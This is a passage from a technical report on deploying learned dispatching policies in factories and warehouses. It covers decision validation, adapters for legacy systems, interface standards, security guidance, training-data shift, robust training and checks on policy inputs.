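In the example, the entries might be "job B", "accepted", "stopped after 20 minutes, faulty material" and "operator removed job". Together with the snapshot, they show whether the policy could have avoided the error. If the snapshot contained the hold, the error lies with the dispatcher, and Hoss and Klarmann call it a visible divergence. If the hold was missing, the divergence is hidden, and the plant needs faster messages more than a better policy. The difference also matters for offline learning, because a policy trained on a log that only marks B as a failure may learn to avoid urgent jobs like B, although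 choosing B was reasonable.

With several machines, decisions can clash even when each candidate set is correct. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann's *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints* (2025) notes that individually valid actions can violate a constraint in combination. On the Hitachi conveyor, for example, two incoming points might each send a pallet to a storage point with only one free place in its queue. The layer could prevent this by reserving the place when the first pallet is committed and marking it as occupied in every later snapshot. Hoss and Klarmann expect the main difficulty in larger plants to be keeping snapshots fresh and consistent across connected machines.

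### What the layer achieved in simulation

Hoss and Klarmann tested the layer on a single simulated machine. A new job arrived every 5.5 to 10.5 time units and took 3 to 8 units to process. The simulation added temporary system blocks, temporary physical faults and human overrides, with probabilities set to 14%, 10% and 7%, respectively. Changes in a job's readiness reached the dispatcher only after a random lag.

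Two heuristics, earliest due date and shortest processing time, were used to choose jobs. Each ran with the layer and with direct execution at three levels of lag, 50 times per condition. Under direct execution, the heuristics also chose only from jobs that appeared admissible, so the operational results mostly measure the benefit of cancelling decisions and provide little evidence about the candidate set.

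The main measure was mean weighted tardiness:

T_w = (1/N) × Σ w_i × max(0, C_i − d_i)

Here N is the number of jobs, and w_i, C_i and d_i are the weight, completion time and due date of job i. This measure is the average time by which jobs finish late, where important jobs count more and early jobs count as zero. The averages over both heuristics at medium lag were as follows.

| Measure | Direct execution | With the layer |
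|---|---|---|
| Invalid dispatches per run | 61.81 | 48.68 |
| Dispatches despite a visible conflict, per run | 15.90 | 0 |
| Mean weighted tardiness | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| Throughput, jobs per time unit | 0.1268 | 0.1267 |

The layer cut invalid dispatches by 21% and tardiness by 43%. Throughput didn't change, but jobs arrived every 8 time units on average and took 5.5, so the machine had time to spare and throughput followed the arrival rate. The experiment didn't test a machine at full capacity, which might lose output while the layer cancels and repeats decisions.

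The benefit depended heavily on lag. In the simulation, 0.85 time units pass between the snapshot and the commitment, a period that Hoss and Klarmann call the decision window. When a job becomes blocked just before the snapshot, the layer can react only if the message arrives in less than 0.85 units. The third column below gives the share of messages that are fast enough, calculated from the range of lags.

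| Lag regime | Range of lags | Lags under 0.85 | Tardiness, direct execution | Tardiness, with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–0.3 | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| Medium | 0.1–1.5 | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| High | 0.5–3.0 | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

At low lag, the layer removed almost all the tardiness. At high lag, most updates arrived after the commitment, and the layer made almost no difference. The remaining gap of 0.62 is small compared with the ±1.55 margin of error for direct execution at medium lag.

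Direct execution did no better at low lag than at medium lag, because it ignores updates that arrive after it reads the state. A plant that pays for faster messages may therefore gain little unless its software also rechecks each decision just before committing it. Waiting longer before each commitment would also catch more updates, but would leave the machine idle longer.

The layer also assigned a cause to every disturbed dispatch, while direct execution assigned none. This is largely because of the set-up, in which the simulator generates each disturbance and already has its cause. In a real plant, sensors or staff have to supply the cause, and Hoss and Klarmann acknowledge that finer categories may require more instrumentation.

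Hoss and Klarmann tested the layer with heuristics instead of a learned policy, to separate its effect from the effects of learning. They did not test it in a real plant, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The size of the improvement depends on the disturbance rates and lags they chose. The relationship between lag and decision window is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it depends on when messages arrive, not on how the dispatcher chooses. A plant can measure its own lag and decision window before it installs a policy.

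### Adapters for old systems

An old MES or WMS rarely supplies data in the form a policy needs, so the plant needs an adapter, a program that translates between the two. Yedidsion and colleagues list connectivity with legacy systems among the main challenges in turning RL into a product. Applied Materials built a software layer that connects the policy's code to both the MES and the simulator. Sharing a layer like this makes it easier to give the policy data in the same format in training and in operation.

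Much of the translation consists of matching identifiers, because one pallet may have different numbers in the ERP system, the WMS and the robot software. According to ISA, Part 7 of its ISA-95 standard defines services for mapping equivalent identifiers to each other. The adapter also has to convert units and store the time of each event separately from the time its message arrived.

VDA 5050 shows why an adapter needs both times. When a robot connects, it gives the message server a message to publish if the connection breaks. VDA warns that the timestamp in this message will always be out of date. An adapter that sorts messages only by timestamp would place the break before all the work the robot has reported since connecting. It might then keep assigning orders to a robot it can't reach.

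### Repeated commands

If the adapter sends a command to move a pallet and gets no confirmation, it can't determine whether the command or the confirmation was lost. If it does nothing, the pallet may never move, but if it repeats the command, the plant may carry it out twice.

The usual way to avoid carrying out a repeated command twice is to give each decision a unique number and reuse that number for every retry. VDA 5050 does this with an order number and an update number. It specifies that a robot ignores a message if the numbers and content match one it has already received. If the update number is lower than the current one, the robot rejects the message as outdated and continues its work. An adapter that created a new order number for each attempt would bypass this protection. If an old MES has no such check, the adapter can keep its own list of commands and query a job's status before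 trying again.

Withdrawing a command is harder than repeating it. VDA 5050 divides a robot's route into a released part, which the robot may drive now, and a planned part, which the fleet control can still change. Because wireless messages can get lost, the fleet control must assume the robot has already driven the released part. It can send a cancellation, but VDA considers this unreliable for the same reason. Hoss and Klarmann's approach of cancelling before commitment avoids the problem. Releasing the route in short sections also helps, although the robot has to stop if the next section arrives late.

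### Time limits and restarts

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* divides the total delay into three parts:

ΔT = ΔT_s + ΔT_i + ΔT_e

The delay between a change on the floor and the policy's response consists of the time for the state to reach the policy, the time the policy needs to compute an action, and the time before the action takes effect. In a model that treats these as a single delay, only the total matters for the decision. The division matters in a system that checks decisions before committing them, because the last check can use messages that arrived during the computation. Even with this check, a slow policy wastes machine time. *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that late dispatching decisions can block available machines and pass idle time on to later operations.

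According to the same paper, calls to a large language model are too slow for the control loop, so its system uses the language model to write dispatching heuristics in the background while faster software makes the live decisions. The acceptable delay varies between plants, so the adapter needs a deadline set for its plant and a fallback for when the policy misses it.

After an outage, the event cache is out of date and a backlog of old messages may be arriving. The adapter should process the backlog and then query every machine and robot for its current state, because a full queue may have dropped some events. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot keeps its order and drives to the last released point, so it may have moved during the outage. If a worker switched the robot to manual mode, the robot has deleted its order, and the dispatcher could wait indefinitely for the delivery. A robot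 that is starting up may send incomplete or invalid state messages, and VDA 5050 forbids the fleet control from sending it orders until startup is finished.

### What the interface standards leave open

ISA-95 mainly covers the exchange between business software at level 4 and manufacturing operations at level 3. ISA's *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (2025), the current edition of Part 1, defines the models and terms for that interface. Dispatching takes place within level 3. Part 3 describes the activities at that level, and Part 6 defines messaging services that also work between level 3 applications. But as Hoss and Klarmann point out, ISA-95 does not define when a dispatching decision is valid, what triggers it or under what conditions a system can execute it. Two systems can therefore exchange a dispatch list exactly as the standard prescribes and still differ on whether a job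 may start.

VDA 5050 covers the orders sent to mobile robots and the reports they send back. *What is the VDA 5050?*, published by IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the standard's technical development, lists version 3.0.0 as the current release. VDA (2026) describes this version as the first to account for freely navigating robots. The standard explicitly excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity measures and the logic of traffic management, such as priorities and deadlock resolution. It also excludes interfaces to other IT systems, so a plant needs a separate connection between the fleet control and its WMS.

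Chip plants use several SEMI standards to communicate with machines. According to SEMI, E5 defines the content of messages and E37 covers their delivery over a network. E30, the GEM standard, specifies which messages to use in each situation and what the machine does in response. SEMI lists the July 2025 revision of E30 as current and limits the standard's scope to machine behavior visible through the communications link.

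The software at the other end of that link is called the host, and GEM does not define how it should behave, according to Cimetrix's *SECS/GEM Terminology*. The standard therefore has no rule for choosing the next lot. A GEM machine can also communicate with only one host, according to the same glossary. If the plant's existing software already fills that role, a learned policy has to send its decisions through that software.

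Work on securing E37 connections is unfinished. SEMI (2026) records that a proposal for a secure version of E37 failed in a committee vote in February 2026. PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a revised proposal, which adds the encryption protocol TLS, then failed on a minor procedural point, although the group largely agreed on the technical direction. According to SEMI, its newer interface for collecting equipment data already requires programs to authenticate themselves. A plant that still uses unsecured E37 connections has to rely on controlling who can reach the machines' network.

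### Keeping the policy out of the control network

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partner agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, such as industrial controllers. The guidance is voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure, which many factories and warehouses are not. It reflects the agencies' judgement and reports no experiments, but its advice on networks applies to any plant with the same kind of equipment.

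CISA recommends that the OT network push data out to the AI system, or to an intermediary, without giving the AI system persistent access. Any new connection should go through the plant's existing demilitarised zone, a buffer network that separates the control network from the business network.

This arrangement suits a model that predicts maintenance needs. It suits a dispatcher less well, because a dispatcher's decisions have to get back into the plant. The policy can run inside the plant network, next to the MES, or it can leave its decisions on a server in the buffer network for the MES to collect and check. With the second option, the MES opens all the connections, and the policy needs no access to the control network. But each collection adds to the delay, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. It advises testing latency and interoperability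 before the system goes into production.

CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is hard to follow when dispatching is fast. The four incoming points of the Hitachi conveyor together need 2,000 to 2,200 decisions an hour, too many for an operator to approve one by one. People could supervise the policy and stop it, but most decisions would take effect before anyone reviewed them. The guidance also calls for a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation, and a plant like this would depend on it heavily.

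The guidance also recommends that logs identify the AI system separately from human users and other machines. This is easy to neglect when an old MES accepts commands only from named user accounts. If the policy sends its commands through a shift supervisor's account, the plant can't reliably tell the policy's decisions from the supervisor's corrections, and the record of human intervention is much less useful.

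## How operating conditions come to differ from the training data

A policy can decide badly even with an up-to-date and complete snapshot of the plant, because the plant may no longer work as it did in the training data. The incoming work, the machines, or the plant's goals may have changed, or the policy itself may have changed how the plant runs. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to define them separately.

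### Four differences, and simulator error

Let x stand for everything that reaches the plant from outside, such as orders and deliveries, and let q(x) be its probability distribution. P(s′ | s, a, x) is the probability that state s′ follows when the dispatcher takes action a in state s and x arrives, and r(s, a) is the reward. Let d_π be the distribution of states that occur under policy π, and let β be the old dispatcher.

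| Difference | Definition | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | q_live ≠ q_train | The product mix shifts, or a seasonal peak brings many orders for a few goods |
| Changed response | P_live ≠ P_train | A worn machine runs more slowly, or a new layout lengthens some routes |
| Changed objective | r_live ≠ r_train | Management puts on-time delivery ahead of throughput |
| Policy-induced shift | d_π ≠ d_β | The learned policy fills a part of the plant that the old dispatcher kept nearly empty |

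Changed inputs can produce states that were rare in training, such as a queue of only urgent jobs. A change in how the system responds to decisions is harder to notice, because the state may look ordinary. If job B takes five hours on a worn machine but the MES still lists four, the policy receives a familiar state and makes the decision that was right when the job took four hours.

A change in objective may not show up in the operating data. The reward is used only in training, so a policy trained for throughput will continue to dispatch jobs for throughput until someone retrains or replaces it.

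Simulator error, the cause of the simulation-to-reality gap, is present from the first day of operation. In the Hitachi simulator, each storage point takes 10 seconds per pallet, or 360 pallets an hour. Suppose the real points also took 10 seconds when the simulator was built, but wear has since raised this to 12 seconds, or 300 pallets an hour. In that case, the plant's response has changed. If the real points had always taken 12 seconds, the simulator would have been wrong from the start. The policy might overload the storage points the same way in either case. Repairing the points could fix the first problem, but the second needs a more accurate simulator, because retraining in the old one would reproduce the fault.

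A policy's own decisions can also move operating conditions away from the training data from the first day, even if the simulator is perfect and the plant never changes. This policy-induced shift matters most for a policy trained on the old dispatcher's logs. Training by trial and error already exposes a policy to the results of its own decisions, although only in simulation.

The shift can be large. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the chip maker STMicroelectronics to simulate a plant and compares how lots spread over seven sectors, or segments of the process flow, under different dispatchers. With one learned policy, the average for sector 6 was 80% higher than under first in, first out, and the average for sector 2 was 24% lower. Another learned policy raised the sector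 6 average by 91%, while choosing lots at random raised it by only 5%.

Yeganeh and colleagues present this comparison as support for including sector information in the policy's input. It also means that a log recorded under first in, first out might contain few examples of sector 6 being as full as it was under the learned policies.

### How small errors compound

Even a policy that imitates the old dispatcher almost perfectly will sooner or later make a different choice. That choice may lead to a state that is rare in the training data, which makes another error more likely.

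Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost over T decisions, where each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy, and π* is the expert it imitates, here the old dispatcher. ε is the probability that the two choose differently, averaged over the states the expert visits.

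T = 500 covers roughly one hour of decisions at one incoming point on the Hitachi conveyor. An ε of 0.001 means one different choice per thousand. If each error cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. Under the bound, it could be as high as 0.001 × 500² = 250, which is half the highest possible cost.

The bound is so high because ε is an average over the hour's 500 decisions. All the disagreement could fall on the first decision, which would then go wrong with probability 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. If the plant never recovered, each hour that began with a wrong decision would cost 500, and the expected cost would be 0.5 × 500 = 250.

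The result is milder when errors are equally likely at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* explains that the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers then errs on all T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Over 500 steps, this gives an expected total of about 107 errors.

| Assumption, with T = 500 and ε = 0.001 | Expected extra cost |
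|---|---|
| An error affects only its own decision | 0.5 |
| An error adds at most 5 to the total cost | at most 2.5 |
| The policy is lost after its first error, and errors are equally likely at every step | 107 |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | 250 |

According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), without further assumptions, every algorithm has quadratic growth on at least one problem, even if it can ask the expert questions during training. But the cost can't exceed T, so with T = 500 the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.002.

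The quadratic bound is too pessimistic for many plants, because they recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Setting u = 5 gives the 2.5 in the table. A lightly loaded conveyor may clear a badly placed pallet within a few decisions, while a full one may stay jammed for much longer. The quadratic bound is therefore more realistic during a seasonal peak than in a quiet week.

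But in this second bound, ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself visits. Shadow mode, in which the policy runs on live data but its decisions have no effect, can't measure that rate. The old dispatcher still controls the plant, so it determines which states occur.

The bound can also be too high when a different choice does no harm, such as sending a pallet to another storage point that is equally close and equally busy. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that an imitator can also avoid the quadratic growth if it knows the plant's transition probabilities, as it would with an exact simulator.

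*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes data aggregation, or DAgger, as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. The method, which Ross and colleagues introduced, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's decisions for the states the policy reached, adds them to the training data and trains again. This suits dispatching quite well if the expert is an existing heuristic, because software can compute the heuristic's decision for any number of simulated states. But the resulting policy still only imitates the heuristic, so it needs another kind of training to do better.

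### Training results on the Hitachi conveyor

Lee and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on logs from six dispatchers and tested each set of models over 50 simulated hours with five random seeds. Three of the dispatchers are heuristics called Low, Medium and High. Low picks a random storage point in the incoming point's own loop, Medium weighs queues and distances, and High also factors in congestion in the loops. A fourth heuristic picks any storage point at random. The researchers added the last two dispatchers in the table to investigate the first results.

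| Source of the log | Random choices | Median hourly throughput, source | Median hourly throughput, trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 4552 | 4599 | +1% |
| Medium | No | 4180 | 4432 | +6% |
| Random | Yes | 4349 | 3142 | −28% |
| Low | Yes | 4150 | 2777 | −33% |
| Least busy point in the same loop | No | 3765 | 2214 | −41% |
| Policy trained by online RL | Yes | 4642 | 2121 | −54% |

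The online RL policy, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator, beat every heuristic. But models trained on its log performed worse than those trained on any other source, achieving less than half the policy's throughput.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Decision Transformers learn badly from logs in which the dispatcher chose partly at random, as the online RL policy does. The other is that stitching works only if the source reaches a certain level of performance.

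The evidence for the first explanation is fairly strong, since all three random sources led to large losses. Only one case supports the second, the least-busy rule, which involves no randomness and still produced a poor model. But that rule also never sends a pallet to another loop, so its log may contain too narrow a range of decisions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this lack of variety from that of the rule's weak performance.

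The experiment also does not show why a model trained on random choices does so much worse than random choice. Random dispatching spreads pallets over all 20 storage points. A model that always picked the option it rated slightly more likely could send one pallet after another to the same point and jam it. Lee and colleagues did not test this possible mechanism.

Random logs can still be useful for training. Yeganeh and colleagues trained policies offline on about seven million decisions by a random dispatcher. The dispatcher's throughput was 21% below that of first in, first out, while the trained policies' throughput was 15% to 18% above it. Their algorithms estimate the value of each action, so they can learn from a bad decision without copying it. Van Remmerden and colleagues had also found random schedules useful for job shops. The problem may therefore come from combining random logs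 with Decision Transformers.

In the Hitachi study, the heavy losses occurred even though the simulated conveyor and its demand stayed the same between training and testing. Policy-induced shift may have contributed, and Lee and colleagues did find that the six sources visited different states. On a three-dimensional projection, the states from Random, Medium and High lay close together, while those from Low, the least-busy rule and the online RL policy formed three separate clusters. But the projection leaves out the states that the trained models visited, so it can't show whether those models had drifted away from their training data.

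Models trained on the Low and High logs together did much better than models trained on Low alone, but Lee and colleagues saw no general benefit from mixing sources of different quality. They also varied the desired return, here the requested throughput, by 100 or 200 around the source's median. The throughput that the models achieved showed no clear relation to the request, so a warehouse could not rely on a higher target to increase throughput during a peak.

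### Training on varied scenarios

One way to prepare a policy for changing conditions is to vary them during training. Before each simulated run, the training software draws a scenario from a chosen range, varying, for example, the product mix, the number of waiting jobs or the pattern of breakdowns. The policy has to learn to make decisions that work across the whole range.

Varying only the random breakdowns during training may not be enough to prepare a policy for changed operating conditions. Stöckermann (2023), in *Dispatching in Real Front-End Fabs with Industrial Grade Discrete-Event Simulations*, trained a policy for a simulated chip plant on two periods from the plant's recent past, which differed in product mix, free machines and number of lots. This policy was much more stable than one trained on a single period with several sets of random events. He then tested it on both periods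 and on two new ones.

| Period | In training | Reduction in tardiness | Increase in completed wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 36.9% | 0.35% |
| 2 | Yes | 22.8% | 0.79% |
| 3 | No | 26.9% | 0.66% |
| 4 | No | 17.9% | 0.13% |

The policy helped in all four periods, and it did better on tardiness in period 3, which was not in its training data, than in period 2. Four periods are too few to estimate how much performance typically drops in a new period.

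In their later study, Stöckermann and colleagues compared two training methods, evolution strategies and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on three plant models. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a policy, let each copy run the simulated plant for several weeks, and build the next round of copies around the best ones. Each copy gets one score for the whole run, which avoids the credit assignment problem. PPO, a common RL algorithm, updates the policy many times during a run, using estimates of how good each decision was.

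The smallest model, Minifab, has five machines. SMT2020, a public test model, has more than a thousand, and a model built from real industry data is about as large but has over ten times as many products. PPO achieved a significant improvement only on Minifab. Evolution strategies improved results on all three models and cut tardiness by double-digit percentages on the two public ones. On the industry model, where experts had tuned the existing heuristics, they reduced tardiness by at most 4% and raised throughput by at most 1%.

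Stöckermann and colleagues then changed the conditions:

- On Minifab, they tested policies against new random breakdowns. Policies from evolution strategies kept part of their improvement if they controlled enough of the machines. Training with more sets of breakdowns made these policies worse, probably because the scores became noisier, whereas PPO benefited from the variety.
- On SMT2020, they trained a policy on 50 days and tested it over six months, during which the load changed. It still beat the reference heuristic, but by less.
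- On the industry model, they trained on two loading scenarios and tested on others. The policy again lost some of its improvement, and on each measure at least one scenario came out slightly worse than under the existing heuristics.

The result on the industry model is the most relevant to a working plant. When the best available gain in throughput is about 1%, even a small drop under new conditions can turn it into a net loss. Stöckermann and colleagues suggest training on more scenarios, or retraining for each new load, which would probably give a better policy for that load but a less robust one.

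Yeganeh and colleagues ran a stricter test in some respects. They used 31 real scenarios that differed in work in progress and operating conditions, with 21 for training and ten for testing. Because neighbouring days in a plant resemble each other, they chose the split to leave as much time as possible between training and test scenarios. They ran each test scenario with three random starting conditions.

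| Dispatcher | Throughput compared with first in, first out |
|---|---|
| Random | −21.2% ± 3.0 |
| Shortest processing time | +13.9% ± 4.1 |
| Best policy trained offline | +18.0% ± 5.3 |
| Best policy trained further in the simulator | +20.7% ± 5.1 |

The learned policies carried over to scenarios they had not trained on. But most of their advantage disappears when they are compared with shortest processing time, a heuristic that needs no training. The best policy's throughput was about 6% higher than that heuristic's. All the scenarios come from roughly one month of production, so the test can't show how a policy would perform in a different season or after a year of wear.

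Changed conditions can hurt heuristics too. In tests by Stöckermann and colleagues, running the job with the least remaining processing time was the best of five heuristics on Minifab. On SMT2020, it finished 18% fewer wafers than first in, first out, and its tardiness was more than 30 times that of the critical ratio rule. A fair test of a learned policy under new conditions should therefore also test the old heuristic under the same conditions.

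### Training for the worst arrival pattern

Training on random scenarios prepares a policy mainly for common conditions, because rare ones have little effect on the average score. Distributionally robust training instead optimises the policy's score under the worst distribution in a chosen set. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to simulated Amazon sorting centres.

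In these centres, robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its surplus packages go to a recirculation chute and are sorted again. The policy decides how many additional chutes each destination should get, from zero to ten, and a solver keeps the total within the number available. The reward for each destination is −1 for each of its packages in recirculation and −2 for each newly assigned chute.

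The best assignment depends on when packages for each destination arrive. The Amazon team took arrival data from four years and grouped them by week into 21 patterns. Each pattern P_g gives the probability that a package belongs to a particular destination and time of day. The robust policy learns a value Q for each state and action that satisfies

Q(s, a) = min_g E_g[r(s, a; X)] + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

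Here X is the day's arrivals, E_g is the average over days drawn from pattern g, and s′ is the next state. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Ordinary training uses the expected reward under one distribution of arrivals. Robust training instead uses the lowest expected reward among the 21 patterns, and the policy then picks the action with the best value.

Taking the minimum over the 21 patterns also covers every mixture of them. If an action's average reward is −10 under one pattern and −30 under another, an equal mixture gives −20, and no mixture of the two gives less than −30. The minimum may come from a different pattern at each step, so the policy is trained for a sequence of arrivals that could be worse than any of the 21 patterns.

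Checking all the patterns at every step is slow. The team estimated that training this way on the large simulation would take about 924 hours on a cloud computer with 64 virtual processors, so they trained a second network to predict which pattern would be worst for a given state and action.

They first compared methods in a small simulation with 10 chutes, 20 destinations and nine artificial patterns.

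| Training method | Packages recirculated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 2.16% ± 2.35 |
| Pattern drawn at random at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45 |
| Worst pattern, predicted by the second network | 0.56% ± 0.18 |
| Worst pattern, found by checking all nine | 0.55% ± 0.13 |
| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% ± 0.14 |

Random variation in training helped, but training for the worst case helped much more and made the results more even. The prediction network performed almost as well as the full search. A separate policy for each pattern was only slightly better, and the site would have to know the day's pattern in advance to use one.

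The large simulation had 187 chutes and 120 destinations and covered 11-hour days with a decision every five minutes. Liu and colleagues at Amazon report that the robust policy cut the recirculation rate by 80% on average and raised throughput by 5.62%, compared with an ordinary policy trained only on data from Year 4. The following averages by year come from their results for the individual patterns.

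| Year of the arrival patterns | Number of patterns | Reduction in recirculation rate | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94% | +27.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 87% | +4.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 84% | +7.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 62% | +2.6% |

The robust policy gained most in the years that were not in the ordinary policy's training data. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more varied data rather than from the training objective. A policy trained on randomly chosen patterns from all four years would be a fairer baseline, but the team gives detailed results for such a policy only in the small simulation.

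The published averages are also not quite consistent with the results for individual patterns. The throughput gains for the 21 patterns average 10.2%, not the published 5.62%. The summary gives a 33.64% reduction in recirculated packages, which is lower than the reduction for any single pattern. Recirculation fell under every pattern, so the direction of the result is clear, but the exact averages are doubtful.

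### What robustness costs

Training a dispatching policy for the worst case can make it perform worse on ordinary days. Suppose one chute assignment sends 10 packages into recirculation on a normal day and 100 on a peak day, while another sends 30 and 40. A policy trained for the worst case would use the second, because 40 is less than 100. But if one day in 50 is a peak day, the first assignment averages 11.8 recirculated packages a day and the second averages 30.2. The second has the lower average only if more than a quarter of days are peak days.

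The Amazon results show a similar trade-off. Under two of the five patterns from Year 4, the robust policy's throughput was 0.99% and 5.85% lower than that of the ordinary policy, which had trained on that year's data. Policies trained separately for each pattern raised average throughput by 9.80% over the baseline, compared with 5.62% for the robust policy. If those summary figures are right, using one policy for all 21 patterns gives about 4% less throughput than training a separate policy for each.

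Whether a policy that handles varied conditions is worth slightly lower throughput in normal ones depends on how often conditions change and how much a bad day costs the business. A sorting centre that misses its truck departures in December may accept slightly lower throughput in March to avoid this. A plant with steady demand might do better with a policy trained for that demand.

The worst-case objective also gives no guarantee outside its chosen set. Liu and colleagues at Amazon tested arrival patterns that no mixture of the 21 could produce, and they report that the robust policy still performed well. But they assumed the same total number of packages every day because they considered the pattern of arrivals more important to the policy than the volume. This is a serious limitation for a seasonal peak, which usually brings more packages as well as a different mix. When most chutes are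 already in use, extra volume could cause recirculation even if the pattern is familiar.

The 21 patterns describe only arrivals, so training on them does not specifically prepare the policy for broken chutes, slower robots or a new objective. Engineers could add such changes to the set, but each addition may make the policy more cautious on ordinary days. Adding an extreme scenario that will never occur would have the same drawback and no benefit. Choosing which scenarios to include therefore requires people who know what has gone wrong at the site before and what is likely to change.

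## Checking what goes into the policy and what comes out

Training on varied scenarios prepares a policy for unusual conditions, but a broken sensor can report conditions that don't exist. A neural network computes a destination from any 44 numbers, whether or not they describe the real conveyor. Lee and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable range for inputs and outputs, but a plant needs more than this because a range for each value catches only some faults.

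### Checks on the inputs

Software can run all the checks below on a snapshot before the policy receives it. The faults are invented, but the plant data come from the Hitachi conveyor's specification.

| Check | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Type | A failed counter sends the text "N/A" instead of a number |
| Unit | Inventory arrives in cartons instead of pallet loads |
| Physical range | 620 pallets are heading to one storage point, although only 500 exist |
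| Range seen in training | 60 pallets are heading to one storage point, and the training logs never show more than 25 |
| Freshness | A count is 40 seconds old, while each incoming point decides about every seven seconds |
| Rate of change | Inventory at a storage point falls by 30 loads in seven seconds, although the point needs 10 seconds per pallet |
| Agreement between fields | The counts of all pallets on the conveyor add up to 470 instead of 500 |

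A range check can miss a unit error. In the four-job queue, it would catch job B's four hours arriving in minutes as "240", because the other jobs take between 2 and 9 hours. But a five-minute job that arrives as "5" looks like a five-hour job. The interface therefore has to state the unit of every field, and the adapter has to compare it with the unit the policy expects.

The two range checks call for different responses. A physically impossible value is an error in the data. When a value is possible but outside the training range, the data may be right, but the policy's decision is doubtful. Replacing such a value with one from within that range could remove a real peak in demand from the policy's input.

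An adapter may attach the current time to an old value, so a recent timestamp doesn't prove that a reading is fresh. On the Hitachi conveyor, the four incoming points together send out 2,000 to 2,200 loads an hour, so each of the 20 storage points gets a new load about every 35 seconds on average. If the count for a point hasn't changed in ten minutes, either the counter has frozen or the point has stopped working, and either fault should trigger an alarm.

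Sudden changes are sometimes real. For example, the recorded inventory may drop by 30 loads at once when staff count the stock and correct the WMS. The software can hold back such a value until a second source confirms it.

Confirming that the pallet counts add up to 500 is a strong check, but the policy's 44 inputs don't contain enough information to do it. They include a pallet on its way to an outgoing point only while it is at a junction, and a pallet at a junction may also be included in a storage point's count. The check needs data from the conveyor's control system in which every pallet belongs to exactly one category. From the policy's inputs alone, the software can check only that the 20 storage counts add up to no more than 500.

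Even with good data, the total may briefly be 499 or 501 while a pallet passes from one counter to the next. The check needs a small tolerance and should raise an alarm only if the difference lasts. Someone also has to change the expected total when a damaged pallet leaves the conveyor. The check will still miss two errors that cancel each other, as when the system records a pallet at the wrong storage point.

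### Rejecting, imputing and clipping

Suppose six pallets are heading to storage point 7 when its counter fails and starts sending −1, an error code. The software can reject the snapshot, replace the reading with an estimate, or clip it to the nearest permitted value.

Rejecting the snapshot keeps false data away from the policy, but the plant then needs another way to make the decision, which the later section on exceptions covers. If a single counter among the 44 inputs failed, the policy could not make any decisions until someone repaired the counter.

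Imputing means replacing the missing value with an estimate. The last good value, 6, is a reasonable estimate for a few seconds. The software can also update it by adding each pallet that it sends to point 7 and subtracting each one that the point finishes. If the other categories add up to 494, subtracting that from 500 also gives 6. But the sum can then no longer serve as a check, because it will always be 500, and an error in any other count will carry over into the estimate unnoticed. Imputed values also need a time limit, and a mark in the decision log so that offline learning doesn't later treat them as measurements.

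Clipping to a lower limit of zero turns the failed counter's −1 into 0, which makes point 7 look like the least busy place on the conveyor. In the worst case, all four incoming points send every load there, about 0.58 pallets a second, while the point can process only 0.1. Its queue of eight fills in about 17 seconds. After ten minutes, about 290 pallets, more than half of those in the system, would be waiting or circling, unless the incoming points ran out of empty pallets first. A hand-written rule such as Hitachi's Medium heuristic is vulnerable too, because it chooses a loop by cost and then picks the storage point in that loop with the fewest pallets on the way.

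If the software silently clips the value to 0, nothing downstream can reveal the fault, because 0 is a valid count that passes every later range check and is logged as a measurement. Staff would see a jam at point 7 and probably blame the policy. Clipping is reasonable for small rounding errors, such as a fill level of 100.4%, if the software keeps the original value and counts how often it clips. Some machine learning libraries clip inputs by default, so a plant may be clipping values silently without anyone having chosen to.

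### Two limits of single-value ranges

Suppose the permitted range for each storage count is 0 to 30. If all 20 counts are 30, every value passes, but the snapshot describes 600 pallets on a conveyor that has 500. Checking the sum catches this error. Engineers can write similar rules for other combinations they know to be impossible, but they won't think of all of them. A later section covers methods for detecting odd combinations of valid values.

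Ranges also produce false alarms. Suppose each of the 44 fields has a range that covers the central 99.8% of its normal values, leaving out 0.1% at each end. If the fields are independent, the share of normal states with at least one value outside its range is

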